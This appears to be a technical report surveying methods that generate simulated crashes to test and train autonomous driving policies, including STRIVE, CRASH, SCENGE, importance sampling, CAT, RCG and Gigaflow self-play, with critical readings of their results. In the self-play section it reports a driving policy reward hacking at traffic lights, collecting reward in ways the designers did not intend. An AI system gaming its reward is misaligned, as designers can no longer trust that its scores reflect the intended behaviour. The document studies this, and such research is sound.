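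Rempe and colleagues ran into the problem that the invented example suggests. Because the recordings contain no collisions, a large plausibility penalty made it hard for any vehicle to hit the planner. They solved this by multiplying each vehicle's penalty by $1 - \sum_t \delta_{it}$, which is close to 1 for bystanders and close to 0 for the likely attacker. This keeps the traffic around the crash ordinary, but the prior least constrains the vehicle that causes the crash.

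Rempe and colleagues used STRIVE to alter fewer than 500 recorded scenes that they had preselected as promising. A rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the scenes, up from 1.2% before the changes. They also compared STRIVE with a method that steers one chosen car without a traffic prior, in a test where the target car replayed a recorded human drive. STRIVE's attacking cars accelerated half as hard and left the drivable area in 10.8% of crashes instead of 16.5%, though that is still a high rate of implausible behavior.

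STRIVE took six or seven minutes to generate a scene with ten vehicles. Its output is a fixed set of paths for one scene and one planner, plus an attempted escape route that shows whether the planner could have avoided the crash. It works only with cars and trucks and assumes the planner has perfect perception. The terms of its objective were balanced by hand, based on a small set of generated scenes.

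### Adversaries that learn to collide

Reinforcement learning can produce an adversary that works in more than one scene. *Learning to Collide* (2020), an early example, trains a scenario generator with the driving software as its environment and rewards the generator for risky scenarios. The generator learns a distribution over scenario settings, such as a cyclist's starting position and speed.

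CRASH, which Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024), in *CRASH*, built on a simple highway simulator, trains a car that chooses a new action at every step and can respond to what the ego vehicle does. Its inputs are the position, heading and speed of both cars. Its reward is

$$r = 400\, r_{\text{crash}} + 4\, r_x + r_y,$$

where $r_{\text{crash}}$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The other two terms reward the adversary for closing in along the road and across it, and penalise it for moving away. They matter because a collision ends the episode and, early in training, seldom happens by chance. With the collision reward alone, the adversary learned quickly when it always started behind and to the left of the ego vehicle, but much more slowly when it could start in any of eight positions.

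After ten million steps of training, the adversary in CRASH crashed into a rule-based ego vehicle in 97% of episodes and into one trained by reinforcement learning in 90%, with only two cars on a two-lane road. CRASH has no traffic prior, so λ is effectively 0. Kulkarni and colleagues deliberately left out recorded driving, arguing that it limits a generator to manoeuvres that someone has recorded. This is a fair objection to priors in general, because the worst driving is recorded least often.

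Kulkarni and colleagues' simplest experiment shows the problem with leaving it out. An adversary that starts behind the ego vehicle learns to speed up and ram it. Like the rear-end hits in the Waymo review, such crashes reveal little about how the ego vehicle drives. They acknowledge that not all collisions are equally informative, and plan to reward those in which the ego vehicle is clearly at fault. Until then, a 97% crash rate may partly measure how hard it is to avoid a vehicle trained to cause a collision.

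### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, can also generate traffic. In training, a program adds random noise to recorded paths and a network learns to remove it. To create new traffic, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many small steps. A designer can make the result more dangerous by adding a push at each step:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k + s\, \Sigma_k \nabla g(\mu_k),$$

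where $\mu_k$ is the network's proposal at step k, $\Sigma_k$ is the noise level, g is the collision objective and s is the strength of the push. The samples then come roughly from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,e^{s\,g(x)}$. Its logarithm is log p(x) + s g(x), up to a constant, so s plays the part of 1/λ and the trade-off is the one in the cut-in example. The practical difference is that sampling yields many different dangerous scenes, while an optimiser returns one at a time.

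SafeSim, a generator of this kind, starts from a recorded scene and a planner. It adds an adversarial term to the clean-up steps of one chosen vehicle while the other vehicles keep reacting normally. The user can choose the type of collision and how aggressive the adversary is. The method needs an accurate gradient, which depends on predicting where the planner will go. A strong adversarial term can also push the samples into regions outside the network's training data, where its estimates of plausible motion are unreliable.

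### Scenes written by a language model

STRIVE and CRASH determine how a vehicle should move but not what kind of danger to stage. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCENGE, a generator that uses a large language model to choose the danger. The user supplies a harmless description, such as a car driving across a corner. The program retrieves relevant entries from a small library of 27 passages of traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that commonly precede crashes. The language model then writes a believable threat that breaks the rules, specifying the adversary's type, position and behaviour as well as the road and the traffic lights. A template turns this into code the simulator can run.

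In one resulting scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, much like the parked van example at the start of this report. A second stage makes the scenario more dangerous. It adds ten background vehicles, picks the four whose movements most affect the ego vehicle and the adversary, and edits 60% of each one's path. The edits bring these vehicles closer to the ego vehicle, leaving it less room, and block its view of the adversary. Editing six vehicles produced fewer collisions than editing two, possibly because the ego vehicle drove more cautiously in visibly chaotic traffic.

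Liu and colleagues tested three driving policies on 800 generated scenarios per method. The policies collided in 82.0% of the scenarios from SCENGE, 75.1% of those from ChatScene (an earlier generator that uses a language model), and 40.1% of those from *Learning to Collide*. The reported gain of 31.96% is SCENGE's lead, in percentage points, over the average of five competitors. It leads ChatScene, the best of the five, by 6.9 points.

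Liu and colleagues ran two further tests of realism. In the first, thirty licensed drivers watched 40 of the scenarios and rated their plausibility at 4.77 out of 5 on average, but they rated no other generator's scenes for comparison. In the second, a real vehicle drove through two staged scenarios on a closed road, 15 times each. It reacted too late to the emerging pedestrian in 73% of runs and did not steer clear of a scooter in 60%. The danger can therefore exist outside a simulator, but Liu and colleagues do not identify the vehicle, so it is hard to know how capable its software was.

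SCENGE is weakest in its final run, where the edited vehicles follow scripts and so can't react to the ego vehicle. The language model also starts from eight basic traffic situations and a library of known dangers when it invents scenarios. It may combine them in new ways, but the experiments don't show it finding a kind of crash that traffic engineers had not already catalogued.

### How often would it happen?

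A generator's crash rate depends on how strongly it is set to cause crashes and which vehicle it targets, so the 27%, 97% and 82% above cannot be compared with one another or with crash rates on real roads. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) defines a safety measure that a regulator would want. Let X be everything the vehicle's surroundings do, with natural distribution p, and let S be the set of cases in which the vehicle gets into danger. The measure is μ = P(X ∈ S), which can be compared with the same probability for human drivers.

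Estimating μ by simulating ordinary traffic is nearly as slow as driving. Importance sampling speeds it up by simulating harsher traffic and then correcting for the harshness. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the procedure. Choose a more dangerous distribution q, draw N test cases $x_i$ from it, record $I(x_i) = 1$ for a crash and 0 otherwise, and compute

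$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The ratio p/q is the importance weight. It reduces how much each crash counts, in proportion to how much more often the simulator produces that crash than real traffic would.

Suppose a tight cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000 and causes a crash 2% of the time. The true rate is then two crashes per million trips. An engineer makes the simulator stage a cut-in on half of all trips and runs 1,000 of them. About 500 have a cut-in and 10 end in a crash. The raw crash rate is 1%, which is 5,000 times the true rate. Each of these crashes has the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the corrected estimate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two per million. Ordinary simulation would need about five million trips to produce ten crashes.

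The correction can also go badly wrong. Suppose the policy has another fault, unknown to the engineer, that causes a crash without a cut-in on one trip in a million. The true rate is now three per million. The 500 trips without a cut-in will almost certainly include no such crash, so the estimate will stay at two per million and look precise. If one does occur, its weight is 0.9999/0.5, or almost 2, and the estimate rises to about 2,000 per million. The method is right on average only because these rare, enormous overestimates offset the underestimates. It works well only if q makes every important kind of crash more common, including kinds nobody has thought of.

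Long drives are also difficult because the weights of all the altered decisions multiply. If each of 100 independent decisions has a weight whose mean square is 1.1, the mean square of the product is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Liu and Feng note that this growth in variance has limited many methods to short scenes with few vehicles.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided the problem by altering very few decisions. Their simulated highway traffic follows patterns measured from instrumented cars in Michigan. Every second, a program calculates a criticality for each manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle: the manoeuvre's natural probability times the chance that it leads to a crash with the ego vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary for that second, and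 all the others behave naturally. The adversary's manoeuvre a comes from the mixture

$$q(a) = \varepsilon\, p(a) + (1-\varepsilon)\, \frac{c(a)}{\sum_{a'} c(a')},$$

where c is the criticality. Because q(a) is never less than ε p(a), no single weight can exceed 1/ε. With ε at 0.5 the limit is 2, which contains the damage when the calculated chance of a crash is wrong. The program altered only about 1.5% of the manoeuvres around the ego vehicle.

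In these experiments, the raw crash rate was far higher than the weighted estimate. The safer of two simulated policies crashed in 4.6% of the 400-metre tests, or one in 22. After weighting, its rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, or about one test in six million. The weighted rates for five types of crash also agreed with those in ordinary simulated traffic, within the precision of the experiment. Reaching that precision took 23,200 tests instead of 141 million, fewer by a factor of about 6,000. For the other policy, the factor was about 500.

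All of this is only as accurate as the traffic model, which was built from driving on dry highways in daylight. The model also assumes that vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently of one another each second, which seems doubtful when two drivers want the same gap. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou et al., 2023) describes matching real frequencies in simulation as a long-standing problem, particularly for rare and dangerous events. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate, and running more tests will not reveal the error.

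### Dense reinforcement learning

In theory, the best possible q generates only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability, so that q(x) = p(x | crash). Every weight then equals μ, and the estimate has no variance. Nobody can build this distribution directly without already knowing μ, but a neural network can learn to approximate the distribution.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, train a network to choose the adversaries' behaviour so as to minimise the variance of the estimated crash rate. Safety-critical moments are rare in driving, a problem known as the "curse of rarity", so they delete all other moments from the training data.

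A three-minute drive with ten decisions a second contains 1,800 decisions, of which only the last 20 might be critical. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to relate the outcome to all 1,800, and discounting almost erases the outcome's effect on the first, as the US 101 crash illustrated. Dense reinforcement learning applies the critical-only gradient from Liu and Feng's theorem, so it keeps only the 20 critical decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the outcome still counts for about 80% of its full value at the first of these.

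Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* describes how the researchers then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on a highway track in Ypsilanti and on the streets of Mcity, a mock town in Ann Arbor, among traffic that existed only in software. The virtual vehicles could cut in or run a red light, and hitting one caused no damage. This removes the main obstacle to letting a real car crash as the drone did, at least for testing.

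Feng and colleagues report that the method evaluates a vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated traffic. Michigan Engineering gives two figures within that range: a factor of 1,000 in its headline, and a 99.99% reduction in test miles, or a factor of 10,000, in its text. The range is wide because the saving grows as crashes become rarer. Because the baseline is simulated traffic, the speed-up does not show that the estimated crash rate would match the vehicle's record on public roads.

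### Generated sensor worlds

These generators mostly determine where things move. An end-to-end policy also needs camera images, and often readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Images reconstructed from recordings are convincing near the recording car's path, but they become unrealistic when the ego vehicle swerves far from it, as it may well do before a crash. A world model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop, can fill in views that no camera recorded.

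Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. The model adapts Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos, and it generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the ego vehicle's actions, rearrange the road layout, signals and other road users, or describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. Examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck blocking the road while facing the wrong way. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

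The first control lets engineers ask counterfactual questions, such as whether the car could safely have kept going instead of yielding. The answer is the model's prediction, so if a generated cyclist swerves more readily than a real one would, a risky decision will look safe. Outsiders cannot judge how often this happens. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

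NVIDIA has published far more about OmniDreams, which it released in June 2026 with code and model weights. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the model trained on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. It takes a first image, a text prompt for weather and lighting, and a moving diagram of lane lines and boxes marking road users. From these it generates video for up to four cameras in real time, and each new stretch of video depends on what the driving policy has just done.

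In standard use, the boxes fix where other vehicles go. OmniDreams therefore mainly renders the crash, and a separate traffic model, recording or adversary has to supply the movements. One variant can continue the motion of an object that has no box, such as an animal inserted into the first image, but the engineer has less control over what the object does.

NVIDIA measured video quality by the statistical distance between generated and real footage. Over 20-second OmniDreams runs, this distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, so quality worsened as the video went on. With an earlier training method, the distance reached 409.2. When the ego vehicle strayed from the recorded path, OmniDreams maintained its quality much better than NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator.

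The most relevant experiment ran four driving policies through 501 scenes in both simulators. The policies ranked in the same order of safety in each, measured by collisions and road departures combined. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* overstates this result by treating it as direct evidence that the model is a faithful stand-in for the real world. Three of the four policies are the same network with four, two or one cameras, so their order is not hard to reproduce. The experiment also counted an incident only if the ego vehicle was within 4 metres of its recorded path. This keeps the comparison fair to the reconstruction but excludes the large swerves for which a generative simulator is most needed.

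The four-camera version generates 16 frames at once, about half a second of video, and the ego vehicle has to commit to its path for that time. At 50 km/h it travels more than 7 metres in that period, which can determine whether it hits a pedestrian. NVIDIA does not report comparing generated collisions, or the seconds before them, with footage of real ones. Realistic rain and lane markings are useful, but they don't establish that a generated driver brakes when a real driver would.

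### Knowing what to ask for

Even when a model can generate almost anything, engineers must still decide which rare events to request. Someone at Waymo, for example, had to think of requesting an elephant. *How to train a self-driving vehicle* argues that no one can anticipate every situation a car will meet. If the dangerous cases are the ones nobody imagined, a better renderer does not help engineers find them.

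Automated search needs a definition of failure but no description of the events that lead to it. In the 2021 highway experiments by Feng and colleagues, one simulated car changed lanes to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit a second vehicle that was doing the same. No engineer had scripted that sequence. STRIVE produced many head-on crashes and hits from behind that its rule-based planner could not avoid under any settings, which pointed to the planner's inability to change lanes. The planner's designers already knew about this flaw, so the result shows that the search can expose a weakness, but not yet that it can find one the designers don't know about.

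But a search explores only the variables it is given. STRIVE has no pedestrians, and CRASH has only one other car. Neither could have discovered Waymo's failure with the hidden police officer, since neither contains officers or signals. A search that rewards only collisions with the ego vehicle would also miss a crash like the one on US 101. Language models can propose a wider range of threats, and a world model can render most of them, so combining the two with a search is an obvious next step. Someone would still have to define failure and check that the generated road users behave believably.

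Even when engineers request the right kind of scene, the request may not be specific enough. Waymo's February announcement included a simulated suburban cul-de-sac under standing flood water, with furniture floating in it. The flooded-road incident that led to Waymo's recall happened two months later. It is unclear from the announcement whether engineers had tested the driving software on simulated floods or had only shown that they could generate one.

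## What driving policies gain from training on simulated crashes

A simulated crash is useful for training only if the policy drives better afterwards, including in situations that the generator did not produce. Most methods repeat the same loop:

1. The current policy drives through a set of simulated scenes, and the program stores its paths.
2. An adversary changes the traffic in those scenes so that the policy is likely to crash.
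3. The changed scenes join the training set.
4. The policy drives through them, and the training program updates its parameters.
5. The search starts again, because the updated policy may avoid the old crashes and have new weaknesses.

### Attacks that keep up with the policy

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT* (short for "closed-loop adversarial training"), express the aim of this loop as

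$$\max_{\pi} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J(\pi, f),$$

where J is the expected total reward of policy π when the surrounding traffic behaves according to f, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of realistic behaviours. The policy should do as well as it can in the worst realistic traffic.

CAT approximates that worst case in nine-second scenes from Waymo's public recordings. A prediction model takes the first second of a scene and proposes 32 paths for one chosen vehicle, each with a probability $P_i$. The program compares them with the policy's last five drives through the same scene and selects the path with the highest value of

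$$P_i \sum_j Q_j\, C_{ij}.$$

Here $Q_j$ is the probability that the policy would repeat drive j. $C_{ij}$ is 0 if the two paths never collide, and otherwise decreases from 1 the later the collision happens. This is the trade-off between danger and plausibility with λ set to 1.

Suppose a gentle cut-in has a probability of 0.3 and causes a collision in one of the policy's last five drives, while a sharp one has a probability of 0.1 and causes a collision in four. If the five drives are equally likely and we ignore the timing of the collisions, the scores are 0.06 and 0.08, so CAT simulates the sharp cut-in and the policy learns to brake for it. Once the sharp cut-in causes a collision in only one of the latest five drives, its score falls to 0.02 and CAT switches to the gentle one. Each selection takes about three seconds, compared with two and a half minutes for STRIVE in the same comparison,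 so the loop can run thousands of times.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies on 400 scenes, using four kinds of traffic, and tested them on 100 other scenes. They ran each test first with the recorded traffic and then with CAT's attacks on the trained policy.

| Traffic in training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT's attacks |
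|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, unchanged | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| CAT's attacks, regenerated during training | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

The attacks in the last column come from the same generator used to train the CAT policy, so those results show only that the policy learned to handle this kind of attack in new places. The crash rate also fell by a third in recorded traffic, which contains no attacks. This is better evidence of a general gain, although the test scenes come from the same data set and simulator as the training scenes, and the recorded vehicles can't react. Regenerating the attacks during training also mattered, since attacks prepared in advance gave only about two-fifths of the benefit on either test.

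Even the best policy crashed in more than one in eight of these short scenes, which Zhang and colleagues chose for their complex interactions. A method that improves policies that crash this often may help a safer policy much less.

### A penalty or a correct answer

CAT trains its policies by reinforcement learning, so training only has to penalise crashes, and the policy finds better actions by trial and error. Imitation learning needs a correct response to copy, which a generated crash doesn't include. In the original recording, the human drove straight on because nobody cut in, and doing the same when a car does cut in would repeat the crash. An expert program can supply the correct response, as in DAgger, or the designer can alter the recording slightly and penalise bad outcomes directly.

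In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) slightly altered recorded drives so that some ended in a collision or off the road, then added terms to the imitation loss that penalised such events and encouraged progress. They computed these terms from the path the network planned, without reinforcement learning. Waymo's own account, *Learning to drive beyond pure imitation* (2018), describes a purely imitative model that drove smoothly in familiar situations but got stuck behind a parked vehicle and could not recover once its path had deviated.

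The full model handled complex situations in simulation and then drove a real car. The test of recovering from a deviation closely resembles the perturbed training examples, so it provides little evidence about how the model handles other dangers. The real drive did not depend on the generator, but it was a demonstration and could not show how much the synthetic collisions had contributed.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, later put both signals into one objective. In simplified form, the policy maximises

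$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + w\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid o)\big],$$

where the reward r encourages distance from other vehicles and the road edge, the second term measures how probable the policy makes the human's action a in situation o, and w sets the balance. The recordings guide the policy where examples are plentiful, and the reward takes over where they are scarce.

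Lu and colleagues selected difficult driving situations without using an adversary. They split more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving into ten-second segments, used a classifier to predict which ones would produce a collision or near miss if an existing planner drove them again, and trained on the most difficult tenth. In the hardest 1% of the test segments, the policy that combined imitation and reinforcement learning crashed or left the road 2.59% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone failed in 4.33%, and the best imitation method failed in 4.21%. The paper's headline result is the combined policy's 38% reduction in failures relative to that imitation method.

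Over all test segments, though, the advantage disappeared. The combined policy failed in 2.81% of segments and imitation in 2.45%, a difference within the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered only 88% of the distance the human had driven, compared with 97% for imitation. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large loss of safety.

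The test scenes were all new recordings, so the result shows a benefit in difficult situations that really occurred. However, the replayed traffic complicates this result. In 15 of the 40 failures that *Imitation Is Not Enough* classifies for the combined policy, a recorded vehicle hit the car after the car had left the human driver's path, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation.

### Choosing attacks that resemble real crashes

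Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding), argue that attacks like CAT's are still too aggressive to be realistic. They reviewed about 1,000 surveillance videos of road accidents, discarded those with poor images, too little footage before the crash or an unavoidable collision, and kept 144. They used vision software to estimate the paths of 385 road users, then labelled each manoeuvre safe, neutral or unsafe by judging how it had changed the danger.

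A neural network first trained on ordinary traffic was then trained with these labels to refine a map of driving behaviour that places similar manoeuvres close together. To choose an attack, the program takes 32 predicted paths, keeps the six that pass closest to the policy's earlier drives, and picks the one closest to known unsafe behaviour on the map. Stoler and colleagues built this selection method into CAT and into SEAL, a generator whose adversaries can react during the scene.

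The resulting policies were tested on two sets of unaltered recordings and five sets of attacks, with each attack set coming from a different generator or a different version of one. Across these seven settings, average success rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. The reported average gain of 9.2% is relative and amounts to about three percentage points. Crash rates barely changed (28.5% to 28.6% with CAT, 31.3% to 30.7% with SEAL). Success rose mainly because the policies left the road less often.

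RCG's benefit extended beyond its own attacks. On attacks from GOOSE, a generator that none of these policies had trained on, RCG raised success from 36.8% to 41.2% with CAT and from 39.2% to 46.0% with SEAL. On the unaltered recordings, the gain was between 0 and 3.7 points, which is small compared with the variation between training runs.

### Fitting one adversary's habits

In the GOOSE scenes, a policy trained without an adversary succeeded 41.0% of the time, slightly more often than the policies trained against the original CAT or SEAL. The differences are within the noise, but training against one kind of attack evidently gave no clear advantage against another.

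A driving policy trained against its latest adversary can lose much of its skill against earlier ones. Kulkarni and colleagues used their CRASH system to alternate between training an adversary against the latest policy and training the policy against the latest adversary, for five cycles. Each round of policy training looked like a success. The final policy crashed in 20% of episodes against the fifth adversary, down from 77% for the previous policy, but it crashed in 58–62% of episodes against the four earlier adversaries.

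CRASH then kept every adversary in a pool and drew opponents from it at random. This reduced the average crash rate over all five adversaries from 64% to 38%, mostly in the first cycle. Drawing the strongest opponents more often gave no improvement (56% to 58%). But the pool-trained policy had practised against all five test opponents, so the 38% measures how well it retained old skills, not how well it would handle a new opponent. CRASH's two-car highway also offers far fewer ways to crash than a city does.

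### Learning to be too careful

A policy can learn the wrong lesson from some crashes even when the adversary keeps changing. Suppose overtaking a lorry earns one point and a crash loses 100, and the car can't avoid a crash if the lorry swerves while they are side by side. If lorries swerve on one overtake in a million, overtaking earns an average of almost exactly one point. If an adversary makes them swerve on one in five, the average is 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19, and the policy learns never to overtake, which is right for the simulation but too cautious for roads where lorries rarely swerve.

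CAT is prone to this problem because its objective is to perform well in the worst realistic traffic, however rare that traffic is. Its traffic prior limits the problem. Attacks from hand-written rules had no such limit, and Zhang and colleagues blame them for over-cautious driving. The crash rate fell, but the share of the route completed also fell by more than ten percentage points. Weighting each crash by its real frequency, as importance sampling does, would in principle correct the imbalance.

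Ordinary driving can suffer in other ways too. In Stoler and colleagues' experiments, training against CAT reduced the average crash rate from 39.0% to 28.5%, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 24.9% to 34.7%. Overall success hardly changed, at 36.1% without an adversary and 36.8% with one, so the crash rate alone would overstate the improvement.

Stronger attacks do not always make better training. Policies trained on RCG's attacks did better than those trained on attacks from CAT and SEAL, although RCG's attacks were milder. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator that made a driving policy crash in 86% of scenes with a single adversary, but that figure does not show what a policy would learn from the attacks. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes another approach in its review of earlier work, which is to train a "teacher"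 to create scenes that are difficult for the driving policy but still solvable.

### Crashing without an adversary

A policy can also learn from accidental collisions. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the road users, each trying to reach its own destination, and the policy learns from all of their experience. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained at Apple over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, with no human driving data. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. The reward combined progress toward a goal with penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres.

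The volume of simulated driving makes up for the rarity of instructive conflicts here. If one arose every 100,000 km (an invented figure), 1.6 billion km would contain 16,000 of them, more than the drone's 11,500 collisions. The program also discarded about 80% of the moments it simulated, which made training 2.3 times as fast. It kept those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than the policy's usual result from that position. Like Liu and Feng's critical-only gradient, this removes moments from which the policy would learn little, but it doesn't require a definition of danger.

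No vehicle had the goal of colliding, but the designers made the traffic more dangerous. They varied the reward between vehicles, so some ran red lights and a few drove against traffic. Up to 5% of vehicles occasionally failed to detect others, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The policy could not identify these vehicles.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best previous result on each. In a simulator built from Waymo recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that only five of those collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. They made that judgement themselves, but they published videos of the failures.

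None of these test scenes came from Gigaflow, and the other vehicles followed different rules from those in training, so the result is much stronger evidence of general skill than a test against the training adversary. The CARLA benchmark is a partial exception, because Gigaflow's roads were altered versions of CARLA's maps. The paper's most striking figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, is less informative because it comes from Gigaflow itself, with every vehicle running the same policy and set to put safety first.

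Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, later trained policies in a similar way on the map of a real city, but their results fell short of Gigaflow's on two of the same benchmarks. They traced the gap partly to reward hacking at traffic lights, where the policy collected reward in a way the designers had not intended, and partly to the lack of any incentive to stop at stop signs. Training a policy to avoid collisions does not by itself teach it traffic law. The Apple team had foreseen a related problem and kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, because when future rewards are discounted, a long wait can reduce the policy's return more than the penalty for running the light.

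*DriveZero* (2026) reports a more direct test of self-play. One policy trained as the only learning vehicle in its simulator, while another trained alongside up to ten copies of itself. Their average scores over six closed-loop evaluations were comparable, even though the self-play policy had twice as many training updates. Gigaflow's success may therefore come more from the scale and variety of its training than from self-play.

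### What an adversary adds

The usual argument for self-play is that the difficulty adjusts automatically. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that traffic becomes more competent along with the policy, which produces harder interactions without manual design. But competent traffic also crashes less. Simulated drivers that are all trained to arrive safely will seldom be inattentive or reckless, as drivers are in many real crashes, which is presumably why the Apple team had to add some of this behaviour. An adversary can behave this way on purpose and keep adapting to the policy's current weaknesses.

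Training on simulated crashes can also expose a policy to useful failures sooner. Gigaflow simulates a million kilometres of driving for less than $5, so its full 1.6 billion kilometres cost less than $8,000. It is this cheap because the policy receives positions and speeds directly. Generating camera images for every vehicle would cost far more per kilometre, which would make a method that finds useful failures in a few thousand scenes more attractive.

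None of these experiments measures that advantage. CAT's policy crashed in 13.4% of its test scenes with recorded traffic and Gigaflow's in 0.4%. Both sets of scenes derive from Waymo recordings, but the rates are not directly comparable because CAT's policy used simulated lidar and learned from 400 scenes, its test scenes were chosen for complex interactions, and the traffic around it could not react. A fair comparison would give two policies the same inputs, reward and computing budget, add an adversary to the training of only one, and test both on scenes that neither policy's training generator produced. Until then, an adversary looks like a way to reduce the simulation needed and reach unusual situations, and Gigaflow's results suggest that a policy can become robust without one.

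### From the simulator to the road

In self-play, a policy trains only against copies of itself, so it may learn conventions that people on real streets don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, address this by adding a little recorded human driving to the training. Adversarial training, by contrast, produces policies that drive as if others were hostile, which people rarely are.

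The physics of a near-crash can also differ from the simulator's. Gigaflow limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, while a typical car on dry asphalt can manage about 8. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 19 metres at the simulator's limit and in 12 metres at the higher rate. A policy trained under the lower limit may swerve when it could have stopped. On ice, the simulator's limit is too high, so the policy would rely on grip that the car doesn't have.

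Sensing is a larger omission. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, and that claims about real driving must wait for methods of transferring policies from simulation to the real world. Zhang and colleagues see more promise for real driving because their scenes come from real recordings. But only the roads, starting positions and original traffic are real. A prediction model generates the attack, and whether the car escapes is determined in simulation.

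A company would have to run two versions of its software, one with adversarial training and one without, to get direct evidence from the road. Serious crashes are so rare that this comparison would take a long time. Counting less serious crashes would give a result sooner, but the training might affect those crashes differently.

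## Why a simulated crash does not by itself reveal its cause

Training against generated crashes can lower a policy's crash rate, as it did for CAT, without teaching the policy which feature of a scene was dangerous. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imitation learning.

### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) presents a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a moment, so in the recordings the light predicts the brake very well. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, and its error on the recordings is low. On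 the road, the light comes on only once the car is already braking, so nothing prompts the network to start braking. The second network has less information but drives well, because it has to rely on seeing pedestrians in front of the car.

The driver's decision a moment earlier is a confounder because it both switched the light on and made it likely that the driver would still be braking. Someone who set the light by hand and watched the driver would soon find that the light has no influence on the braking.

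De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on tasks simpler than driving: a toy car that has to climb out of a valley (MountainCar), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the input, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The extra information made the policies worse. Some needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, and others never reached it. In Pong, the policy given this number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played.

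In a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that received the car's recent positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions against the other policy's 3.4, although both numbers varied widely between runs.

Their remedy has two stages. They first train one network to imitate the expert with a random selection of its inputs switched off, so that it can act under any hypothesis about which inputs matter. If G is a list of ones and zeros marking the inputs left on, the policy is

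$$\pi_G(x) = f\big([\,x \odot G,\; G\,]\big),$$

where ⊙ multiplies each input by its one or zero. With 30 inputs there are about a billion possible lists. In the second stage the program picks a list, lets the policy act, records the total reward and fits a linear regression that estimates how much each input helps or hurts. It then tries the promising lists more often. A policy that relies on the previous action earns little, so the regression soon marks that input as harmful.

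On MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the correct set of causes in tens of trials. A version that asked the expert for the right action, instead of using rewards, also worked on those two tasks but failed on the Atari games. The method needs inputs that each represent one quantity. Its results got worse when the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each mixed several quantities, and the pixels of a camera image are mixed in the same way.

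### Copying the last action

A similar problem is common even without a brake light on the dashboard. A car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, and its policy makes ten decisions a second. The expert's action is "brake" 299 times and then, when the light turns green, "accelerate". A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is right in 299 cases out of 300, but it will never leave the junction.

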